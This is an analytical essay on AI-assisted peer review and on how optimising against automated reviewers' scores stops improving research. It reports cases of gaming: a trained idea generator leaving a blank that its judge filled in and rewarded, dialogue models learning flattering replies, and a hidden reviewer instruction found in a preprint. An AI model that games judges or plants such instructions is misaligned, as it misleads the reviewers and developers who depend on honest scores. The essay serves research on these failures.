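AAAI's official AI reviews, which carried no scores, did better than human reviews on six of the nine criteria in the conference's survey. Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, found the largest leads in spotting technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to +2) and raising new points (0.61).

The deficits on the other three criteria were smaller: 0.38 points for overemphasising minor issues, 0.22 for containing technical errors and 0.11 for making wrong or unhelpful suggestions. In written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. The system was also weaker on significance in a test with 783 planted flaws, where it found 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those that concerned a paper's significance.

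The survey probably makes the AI reviews look better than they were. People chose whether to answer, and they knew which reviews came from a model. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors judge reviews more harshly than committee members do, this difference alone would favor the AI reviews. Authors may also resent human reviews that came with low scores, whereas the AI reviews had no scores. Consistent with this, authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, though both groups preferred them.

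Leaving out the scores was a sensible precaution, because a model's written criticisms can be useful even when its ratings are far too generous. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers. GPT-5, which Verma identifies as the model behind the AAAI system, accepted about two-thirds.

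A minority of committee members said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper, so AAAI's AI reviews could still have affected decisions. The survey doesn't record whether those changes were for the better. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show how many decisions the reviews changed. Some respondents worried that authors would start to write for the AI reviewer, but a one-year pilot could not test this.

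### The trials at NeurIPS and EMNLP

The NeurIPS 2026 experiment has the comparison group that AAAI lacked. NeurIPS randomly assigns each of a participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no AI help, open-ended use of a language model inside the reviewing site, or more structured use of the same model. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. The site records all of the reviewers' prompts and the model's responses, which should measure AI use much better than a detector or a survey. However, both authors and reviewers have to consent, so the results may not apply to reviewers who would rather hide their AI use. The experiment also mainly measures the quality of the review, not whether the reviewer's judgment has become easier to game.

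EMNLP, a large language-technology conference, is studying AI reviews that play no part in acceptance decisions. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes a comparison of the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI-written reviews, and states that taking part in the survey does not affect whether a paper is accepted. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes the EMNLP project as an initiative to give authors AI-generated feedback. The project can show whether the feedback is good, but not what happens when AI reviews influence acceptance decisions.

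ICML offered authors AI feedback even earlier, before the 2026 deadline. A Google tool commented on about 4,500 papers, and ICML did not show the comments to reviewers or area chairs. Authors who fix real errors in response improve their papers. They may also pick up the tool's preferences, with the conference's encouragement and without trying to game the review.

### Has gaming changed any decisions?

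None of these studies shows that gaming changed an acceptance decision. The KAIST paper comes closest, because it was due to appear at ICML 2025 when Nikkei Asia reported the hidden instruction in its preprint. But the article doesn't establish that the version sent to reviewers contained the instruction, that any reviewer used AI, or that the paper would otherwise have been rejected.

Some evidence suggests that AI reviews can affect decisions even without gaming. A 2024 study by Latona and colleagues, cited by Biswas and colleagues, concluded that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates. The ICML experiment found no such effect from allowing AI help, and its random assignment makes it stronger evidence about the effects of that policy. Scores and acceptance rates might still rise when reviewers hand over the whole judgment to AI.

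Gaming can change a decision only if a reviewer relies on a model that responds to the changes in the paper, and the resulting review sways the area chair. Reviewers probably often rely on models. ICLR 2026 had about 3.9 reviews per paper, so if the 21% of reviews that were AI-generated were spread at random, roughly 60% of papers received at least one. But the gain is likely to be small. If a model supplied one of a paper's four scores, and rewriting raised that score by Baumann's average of 0.45 points, the paper's average would rise by about 0.11 points. That would matter only for papers very close to the acceptance threshold, though a large conference has many of them.

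A presentation-only revision is also hard to detect because it looks like ordinary editing, and nobody sees how the original would have done. ICML's random assignment is one way to look for an effect. If tuning works because reviewers use AI, papers that show signs of tuning should do better relative to other papers under the permissive policy than under the ban.

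## When does optimising for a reviewer's score stop improving the work?

Best-of-n selection, in which an AI research system keeps the highest-scoring of many drafts, can improve the research even if the reviewer is a poor judge. How long the improvement lasts depends on the kind of errors the reviewer makes.

### Picking the best of n drafts

Suppose that quality and score each follow a bell curve across the drafts, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Let r be the correlation between them. If the two are jointly normal, meaning that a plot of one against the other forms a single oval cloud, a draft whose score is s standard deviations above average has an expected quality of r × s. For the highest scorer, this gives

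expected gain in quality = r × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest draw as 3.078 for n = 10 and 5.015 for n = 100. The bell curve is symmetric, so m(n) is half of that. For n = 1,000, a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24. With r = 0.3, the results are:

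| Drafts (n) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

A weak reviewer can therefore be quite useful, since a gain of 0.97 standard deviations takes a draft from the 50th percentile to about the 83rd. But the returns diminish: going from 10 drafts to 100 adds 0.29 standard deviations, and the next 900 drafts add only 0.22.

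Studies have found correlations between automated and human scores ranging from 0.15 for Baumann's reviewers to about 0.6 for Yang's, so an r of 0.3 is within the observed range. But those studies compared papers by different authors. Drafts from one project are much more alike, and a smaller spread in quality usually lowers the correlation. If the drafts differ only in presentation, their research quality is the same, so r is zero and selecting among them doesn't improve the research, whatever the value of n.

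### The winner's curse

The highest score nearly always overstates the quality of the work that received it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value.

Suppose a draft's score is the sum of its quality, the reviewer's preferences and luck (S = V + B + e). If the three parts are independent, quality accounts for r² of the variance in scores, where r is the correlation between quality and score. It accounts for the same share of the top-scoring draft's lead over the average. With r = 0.3, that share is 9%. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring of 100 drafts will score about 2.5 points above average, but its quality will be only 0.23 points above average. The other 2.3 points come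 from the reviewer's preferences and luck.

Averaging several reviews of each draft reduces only the random noise in its score. If noise makes up half of the score variance that is unrelated to quality, averaging many reviews could raise r from 0.3 to at most 0.41, and the gain from choosing among ten drafts from 0.46 to at most 0.63.

The winner is also unlikely to be the best draft. Gwern points out in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* that, unless two measures are perfectly correlated, the chance that the same draft is top on both shrinks toward zero as the number of drafts grows. The winner can still be well above average, so this matters less than it might seem.

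Under these assumptions, more selection never lowers the expected quality. The winning score will overstate the draft's quality, but discounting every score by the same factor doesn't change which draft wins.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can separate it from the goal. One is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. The winner's curse is an example: a draft might win partly because the reviewer likes its framing and its reviews were unusually generous. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is also the easiest to correct for, by discounting high scores.

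Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for high scores favours work for which the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Among ordinary papers, more experiments usually mean better evidence, so a reviewer may reward each extra one. A search for high scores could then find papers with fifty trivial experiments, a kind of paper nobody included when checking the reviewer. The relationship can also change abruptly. Impressive results usually indicate a good method if the authors ran the experiments, but not if the writing system made up the results, as it did in the simulated conference with DeepSeek papers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

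In causal Goodhart, someone acts on a feature that accompanies quality but does not produce it. Suppose a laboratory notices that highly rated papers often contain formal theorems and has its writing system add one to every paper. Good papers may contain theorems because their authors understood the problem deeply, and adding a theorem does not supply that understanding. Once every paper has a theorem, the reviewer can also infer less about a paper's quality from seeing one.

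Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from those of the people who rely on the score. Conference organisers want good papers, while authors want their papers accepted, so an author who knows which model will review a paper may tailor the paper to that model. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the cobra effect, named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people began breeding cobras because the authorities paid for dead ones.

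These forms often occur together. The calculation with r covers only the regressional form, so it is not reassuring when any of the others is present.

### Rare but very large errors

A rare flaw in the reviewer can make choosing from more drafts produce a worse paper. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains something that makes the reviewer score it above every draft without it, regardless of quality. Otherwise the scores behave as before, with r = 0.3. Ten drafts will rarely include one that triggers the flaw, so the expected gain is still 0.46. With 100 drafts, the expected gain is 0.68, compared with 0.75 without the flaw. With 1,000 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the flaw, and the expected gain drops to 0.41, slightly less than with ten drafts.

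*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, if a reviewer's error is independent of the work's quality, the effect of extreme selection depends on how quickly large values of each become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay, as with financial returns. The bell curve is light-tailed. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, work that scores above a very high threshold is on average no better than work chosen at random, because such a high score is most likely due to a very large error. If the error has a very light tail and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold keeps improving the selected work.

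Developers who train a model on a score often try to limit such problems by keeping the model close to its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the probability that the trained model produces output x and Q(x) is the probability that the starting model does. It is zero if the models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours outputs that the starting model rarely produced.

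Kwa and colleagues show that this safeguard can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score, with a KL divergence close to zero and no improvement in quality, by very rarely producing an output with an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such models exist, but not that training would find one, and they think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow.

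They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by another language model roughly followed a bell curve. They searched deliberately for high-scoring strings too, but using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.03, with a large increase in KL divergence. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

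A maximum score of 10 limits how large a reviewer's errors can be, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. The limit would not prevent the damage in the rare-flaw example, where a flawed draft only has to receive a 9 while sound drafts receive a 7.

Even when a reviewer's errors are light-tailed, selecting for higher scores can stop improving quality if the errors depend on how good the paper is. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, a reviewer scores very good and very bad papers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones, those within one standard deviation of the average. These errors are light-tailed and average to zero at every level of quality. Yet the very highest scores go mostly to middling papers with lucky reviews, because such luck is more common than papers good enough to earn those scores. Kwa and colleagues state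 that the expected quality of the top scorers falls to the average as the threshold rises. Working through the example gives a limit of one standard deviation above average instead, but either way, quality eventually stops improving as selection gets stricter.

Overoptimisation can be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law and proves that which one occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If the reviewer's errors are independent of quality, the highest-scoring draft is on average at least as good as a randomly chosen one. It can be worse on average only if the features that raise the score tend to come with lower quality, as invented results do.

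### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimisation increases. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. They trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of the large model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

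They tried two kinds of optimisation, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to raise the score. In both cases, the true score at first rose and later fell while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in true score:

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(a − b × d)

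reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly overoptimisation sets in. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d can be calculated for any number of drafts. To find the peak, write the gain as a × d − b × d². Its slope is a − 2b × d, which is zero at

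d = a/(2b)

where the gain is a²/(4b). Beyond this point, additional drafts make the result worse, and at d = a/b the whole gain is gone.

The earlier normal model corresponds to b = 0. For n between 10 and 1,000, m(n) is about 1.3 times d, so a correlation of 0.3 gives a ≈ 0.4. If b = 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the gain peaks at d = 0.4/0.2 = 2, which means a KL divergence of 4 and about 147 drafts. The peak gain is 0.40 standard deviations.

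| Drafts (n) | d | Gain in the normal model | Gain with a = 0.4, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.28 | 0.26 |

The curve is very flat around its peak. Ten drafts achieve 83% of the maximum gain, and going to 1,000 loses only about 5% of it. Overshooting with best-of-n selection does little harm in this example because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

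Training offers less natural protection than best-of-n selection. In Gao's experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a long run could go far past the peak in true score. This peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where a and b are the values measured for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, but it reached a higher true score at its peak. A penalty on KL divergence gave no better trade-off than stopping early.

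The fall in quality is evidence against the simple normal model, in which expected quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores in open reward models, and suggest that the errors in Gao's experiments depended on quality. But they don't rule out heavy tails in the reward models that Gao used.

### How well the curves have held up

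Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models that wrote short answers to everyday instructions, scored by reward models trained for the purpose. A general-purpose model prompted to review papers is a different kind of judge, so the coefficients a and b would have to be measured for it. The large reward model stood in for human raters, so the curves leave out any gap between a human rating and the quality it is meant to measure, and that gap is large for research papers. The researchers also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends may not hold for models that can.

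Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. But a quadratic curve in d, the form Gao used for best-of-n selection, fitted about equally well, so these data can't settle which formula is right.

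Khalaf and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the rise and fall. They prove that, under certain conditions, expected quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. If this always held, a developer who saw quality rise and then start to fall could rule out every larger n.

The theorem is too broad as stated, because it allows any bounded measure of quality. In the example with the rare flaw, quality falls to about 0.27 standard deviations above average at around 3,000 drafts and then rises again, because by then several drafts have the flaw and their other merits determine which one scores highest. The conclusion holds for best-of-n selection if average quality changes direction at most once as the score increases.

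The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons withstood optimisation better, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, then selected among as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts.

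The formula's dependence on M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains when the labels were clean, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. A plain logarithm did nearly as well, and for the smallest reward model the two fits were statistically indistinguishable. With either fit, extra data adds little to the peak gain. If the formula is right, 500 times as many comparisons, the full range in the experiment, would raise the peak gain by only 40%, and the number of drafts worth comparing would grow roughly in proportion to M. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a model against the score.

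In their theory, quality levels off but does not fall, because the score is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons and so already discounts unfamiliar work. A language model's rating of a paper is not guaranteed to do the same. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey of reward models for reasoning tasks, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that many still perform poorly on unfamiliar material. They also warn that accuracy on standard tests may not predict how well a reward model works for best-of-n selection or training.

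### When a weak reviewer is still useful

The safest use of a weak reviewer is mild selection. With r = 0.3 and normal errors, discarding the lower-scoring half of the drafts raises the average quality of the rest by 0.24 standard deviations, about half the gain from choosing the best of ten. A rare flaw does little harm here, because a flawed draft is only one of many that are kept, not the single draft chosen. Someone can then choose among the remaining drafts in another way, such as by reading them.

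Selecting more strongly on a reviewer's score works only if the reviewer's errors are thin-tailed, and typical scores provide little evidence of whether they are. In the example with the flaw, 999 drafts in 1,000 look normal. The highest-scoring drafts therefore most need an independent check. If they are no better than drafts with somewhat lower scores, a larger search is unlikely to help.

The generator should also have no way to learn which features the reviewer overrates. A fixed model that never sees its scores produces flawed drafts only by accident. Revising in response to reviews can make such drafts more common, and training on the scores can make them routine. If training raised the share of flawed drafts from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, even a set of ten drafts would contain at least one flawed draft 65% of the time, and the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring draft would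 fall from 0.46 to 0.21. A reviewer can therefore be good enough to choose among a fixed model's drafts but too weak to train that model.

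## Do AI research systems learn to exploit their automated reviewers?

Models trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge, and researchers have observed this in a model being trained to propose research ideas. There is much less evidence about systems that write whole papers, partly because the best-known one has not been trained on its reviewer's scores.

A system can get an undeserved high score without having learned to exploit its reviewer. In plain selection, the system keeps a draft that the reviewer happens to overrate, and the model that wrote it stays the same. Learned exploitation, usually called reward hacking, changes the model so that it produces more of whatever the reviewer overrates. Both can happen without any intent to mislead. Showing that a system meant to deceive requires evidence from its reasoning or behaviour, such as a plan to hide a broken rule.

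*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about using AI agents for AI safety research, makes a related distinction between sabotage by a scheming agent and systematic errors that nobody detects. It argues that such errors could leave people wrongly confident in the results even if no agent tried to deceive them.

### How The AI Scientist uses its reviewer

*The AI Scientist* describes the 2024 version of a system that starts each run from a small working program, such as one that trains a tiny language model. The system proposes ideas, rates them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and discards any that closely resemble published work. It then edits the program, runs up to five rounds of experiments and writes the paper section by section. The automated reviewer, built on GPT-4o, reads the PDF only at the end of the run and returns scores, comments and a decision.

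The design allows the system to see the scores of its earlier papers before it proposes new ideas, which would create a feedback loop. But in the experiments, the researchers generated ideas without waiting for the reviews, to produce many papers at once. They noticed no fall in the average review score. If the system had been using the feedback to learn what its reviewer scores highly, leaving it out should have lowered the scores.

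The researchers validated the reviewer on 500 human-written papers from ICLR 2022. Its verdicts were too strict, rejecting 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. When the researchers instead accepted every paper with an overall score of at least 6, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on accepted and rejected papers) reached 65%, compared with 66% for humans. Claude Sonnet 3.5's verdicts were too lenient, accepting 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, and it needed a cutoff of 8.

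There was no comparable set of human decisions for the generated papers, but the researchers looked through them and agreed with the reviewer that those written with Claude Sonnet 3.5 were the best. They also examined one paper closely. It named a processor type that the system had no way of knowing about, and it presented a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement on a measure where lower is better. The reviewer rejected the paper but rated its soundness 3 out of 4 and listed neither problem among its five criticisms. The system can't have learned these flattering errors from the reviewer, because it never received the scores.

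Yamada and colleagues also tested the current reviewer on human papers from 2025, which its underlying model could not have seen in training. Balanced accuracy was 66%, but the reviewer accepted 52% of the papers ICLR had rejected. They then used the reviewer to compare papers The AI Scientist had written with different models. Scores rose with the model's release date and with the computing power used for each paper, and they conclude that better models write better papers.

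This is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it, because newer models may also be better at writing what automated reviewers like. Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting human-written papers with a newer GPT model raised their scores more than rewriting them with an older one.

Human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop read three of the generated papers. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance at the workshop, which took 70% of submissions. The other two scored too low. The researchers withdrew the successful paper, as they had planned, and judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. They had chosen the three papers for fit with the workshop's topic, working code and correct formatting. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the papers with the highest automated scores, which a system selecting by score would keep,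 deserve those scores.

### Training on a reviewer's scores

In CycleResearcher, a system by Weng et al. (2025), one model writes papers, a reviewer model scores them, and training makes the first model more likely to write papers like those with high scores. Weng et al. validated the reviewer model by comparing its scores with human scores for human-written papers.

The reviewer is validated on ordinary human papers before the optimisation, so its accuracy may not carry over to papers from a model trained to score highly. A higher score from the same reviewer model can't show whether the papers have improved. Human readers could judge this, and a held-out reviewer could to some extent.

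How often a system gives rewards also matters in training. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that models that score each step of a solution are often better at choosing among finished solutions to a reasoning problem than models that score only the whole. In reinforcement learning the advantage is less clear, and models trained on step scores may exploit them severely, perhaps because the scores are noisier. A research system that rewarded every stage of a project could have the same problem.

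### What went wrong in Debate as Reward

*Debate as Reward* (2026) contains the most detailed account of a research system exploiting its judge. Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to suggest an idea for a method when given a research question taken from an accepted ICLR or NeurIPS paper. The model wrote several ideas for each question, and a judge gave each idea a reward of 1 or 0. Training made the model more likely to write ideas like those that received a 1.

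The judge compared each idea with the one in the original paper and rewarded a match instead of rating the idea's quality, because language models are better at detecting similarity than novelty. A reviewer of new research has no original paper to compare against.

The model exploited the judge anyway. Some ideas became extremely long, while others stayed vague or included a lot of specific but irrelevant detail. In one case, the model left a gap where the idea should have been. The judge could see the question and the original abstract, so it filled the gap with an idea from its own reasoning. It then compared that idea with the abstract, found a good match and gave the full reward of 1.

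Salimi and colleagues write that the model did this intentionally, but their evidence can be explained without intention. Training samples many outputs and reinforces those that earn a reward, so one accidental gap that fooled the judge would be enough to make gaps more common.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions before replacing the single judge with three agents. Two analysts break the original method and the proposed one into parts and argue about whether the core contributions match, and an evaluator reads the exchange and decides. The agents must ignore details such as the choice of dataset. Salimi and colleagues also changed the training algorithm, because the standard version gave longer answers too much influence regardless of quality, so some of the excess length may have come from the algorithm rather than the judge's preferences.

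To compare judge designs, they collected 177 ideas from several training runs, and seven experts voted on whether each idea matched its paper. They used these examples only to test the judge, not as the reward. Precision is the share of rewarded ideas that the experts considered a match, and recall is the share of the experts' matches that the judge rewarded. The original single judge had a precision of 0.85, so 15% of its rewards were mistakes.

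| Judge design | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Two analysts and an evaluator (final design) | 1.00 | 0.300 |
| Three analysts and an evaluator | 0.962 | 0.372 |
| Moderator, analyst and evaluator | 0.897 | 0.322 |
| Analyst, critic and evaluator | 0.977 | 0.205 |
| Moderator, analyst and critic, no evaluator | 1.00 | 0.033 |

The final design gave no false rewards in this test, but it missed 70% of the good matches. That tradeoff is sensible for training, because a false reward teaches the model an exploit, while a missed one mostly slows its learning. The misses could still do harm if they follow a pattern, for instance if the judge tends to overlook good ideas described in unfamiliar terms.

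Perfect precision is also less impressive than it sounds. With a recall of 0.30, the judge can have rewarded at most 53 of the 177 examples, and a judge with a true error rate of about 5% could still make 53 correct awards in a row. Salimi and colleagues chose the design after trying many others on the same examples, which favours a design that happens to suit those examples. All three agents run on the same model, so they may share blind spots. The examples were also fixed, so they can't include exploits that a generator discovers while training against the new judge.

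Human ratings are a better test. Experts rated ideas for 30 open research questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which system wrote them. Average novelty was 3.43 for the trained model and 2.83 for the untrained one, and effectiveness was 3.38 against 2.93. Feasibility was slightly lower after training, at 3.13 against 3.29, although Salimi and colleagues describe the trained model's ideas as more feasible. The trained model wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it considered most novel, while the untrained model wrote only one.

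Human experts therefore saw an improvement on two of the three criteria, though the extra attempts may explain some of it. Reward hacking was a serious problem during development, but it does not seem to have made the final model useless.

### Exploited judges in other tasks

A study of everyday conversation shows how much a score can differ from quality. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small Qwen model in two ways to predict what a person would say next. In one, another copy of the same model gave each predicted reply a reward of up to 2 for how closely it matched the meaning and information of the real one. The other directly increased the probability the model gave to the real reply.

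They then showed two people a predicted reply and the real one, unlabeled, and asked which was more natural and appropriate. If the predicted replies were as good as the real ones, people would choose them about half the time.

| Training method | Average log-probability of real replies (higher is better) | Wins against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
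| Judge's score, reasoning before the reply | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of the real reply, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of the real reply, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's score rose throughout training, to about 1.4 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. But the models had learned to write long, overly accommodating replies full of unnecessary affirmations, and they won none of the human comparisons. The human judgments are stronger evidence than the log-probabilities, because a model can write good replies that differ from the real ones.

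Reasoning before the reply raised the judge's score but made the predictions worse, whereas reasoning helped when the training target was the real reply. A more capable generator could therefore make a weak judge more dangerous. However, both the judge and the generator had only 3 billion parameters, and a large commercial reviewer may be much harder to fool.

A system can also exploit its reviewer without any change to its weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024), a language model revised essays in response to a model judge. The judge's scores rose, but human ratings of quality did not. AI research systems do something similar when they revise a paper after each automated review, except that a paper also contains experiments, which rewording can't supply.

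One alternative is to train the evaluator on experimental outcomes instead of opinions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a model to predict which of two ideas had performed better on a benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model was right for 77.1% of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But an evaluator can learn to exploit its own training reward, even before any research system tries to exploit the evaluator. The first attempt to train a version that explained its predictions used reinforcement learning alone, and it led to "consistent reward hacking" and incomplete explanations. Starting with examples of sound reasoning helped, and the resulting model was right for 71.35% of pairs.

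An automated reviewer can also overrate bad work from a generator that has never seen its feedback. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) report that AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82.0%.

### What experts made of the agents' research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, compared automated reviews with reviews by researchers who had already written papers on the same questions. They took the research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

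A reviewing agent, which saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form, assessed each of the research agents' drafts, and three outside AI reviewing tools gave further opinions. The reviewing agent did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds. It also found many of the faults that the experts later named. Both the reviewing agent and the experts objected that the research agent had hand-picked the personality traits studied in one paper, and that the other paper drew a sweeping negative conclusion from a few failed tests.

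The agents responded to this criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and the reviews remained negative. One expert found one revised paper so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. The automated reviewer criticized the same paper for its long arguments with hypothetical reviewers. Repeated reviewing seems to have made the writing worse without raising the score.

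One of the outside tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Relying on the most lenient of several reviewers is a form of selection, even when the paper stays the same.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for reward hacking in the agents' code and in the records of their model calls. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a conclusion more attractive. The agents started with more marketable claims and abandoned them for negative results. Some of the collaborators thought settling so early for a negative result was similar to reward hacking. It gave the agents something they could finish, but it didn't persuade their reviewers.

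The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. The scores were so low that this probably didn't change the outcome. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer able to recognise bad research could drive rapid progress if developers trained agents on its scores. They add that two bad papers can't show whether the automated reviews recognised quality or would have rejected anything. The evidence is also limited because these agents had not been trained against the reviewer, and the idea generator in *Debate as Reward* found its judge's weaknesses only when trained against it.

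### Anthropic's automated researchers

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, looks much more successful in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The Anthropic researchers gave agents ten known problems with language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents devised training methods to reduce each problem in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

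No reviewer scored the agents' write-ups. Each agent trained the target model with its own method, and a separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks, some marked by fixed rules and others by a language model. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't make up for failing one benchmark by exploiting another.

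The agents never saw the test questions and did not know about a further benchmark, on which the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. The methods chosen for further testing also did better on almost every comparison in Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. Some of the improvement was real, but it depended on having several different measures.

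These checks show that the methods work to some extent, but they don't measure how good the methods are as research. Chen and colleagues also compared the methods with ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method scored higher on all seven problems the researchers worked on. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods.

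The difference from the study by Kirgis and colleagues is probably due more to the task than to the agents. When an agent is reducing a known fault, it can measure the result and try again many times. An open research question also requires judgment about what would count as an answer.

Chen and colleagues used something closer to an automated reviewer in two additional runs, where a method could proceed only if a language model rated it novel enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas were rated 36 and 41, but they had not gone through this filter, so selection alone could explain their lower ratings. In the Petri audit, an independent measure, the method with the higher novelty rating did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

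In another experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, aiming to improve its score on the Petri audit. The best resulting model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Chen and colleagues rejected data that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested or to refuse harmless requests, which blocked two obvious ways to exploit the audit. But because the agents were optimizing for Petri, it could no longer serve as an independent check, so this result is weaker evidence than the earlier ones.

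### Did any system cheat on purpose?

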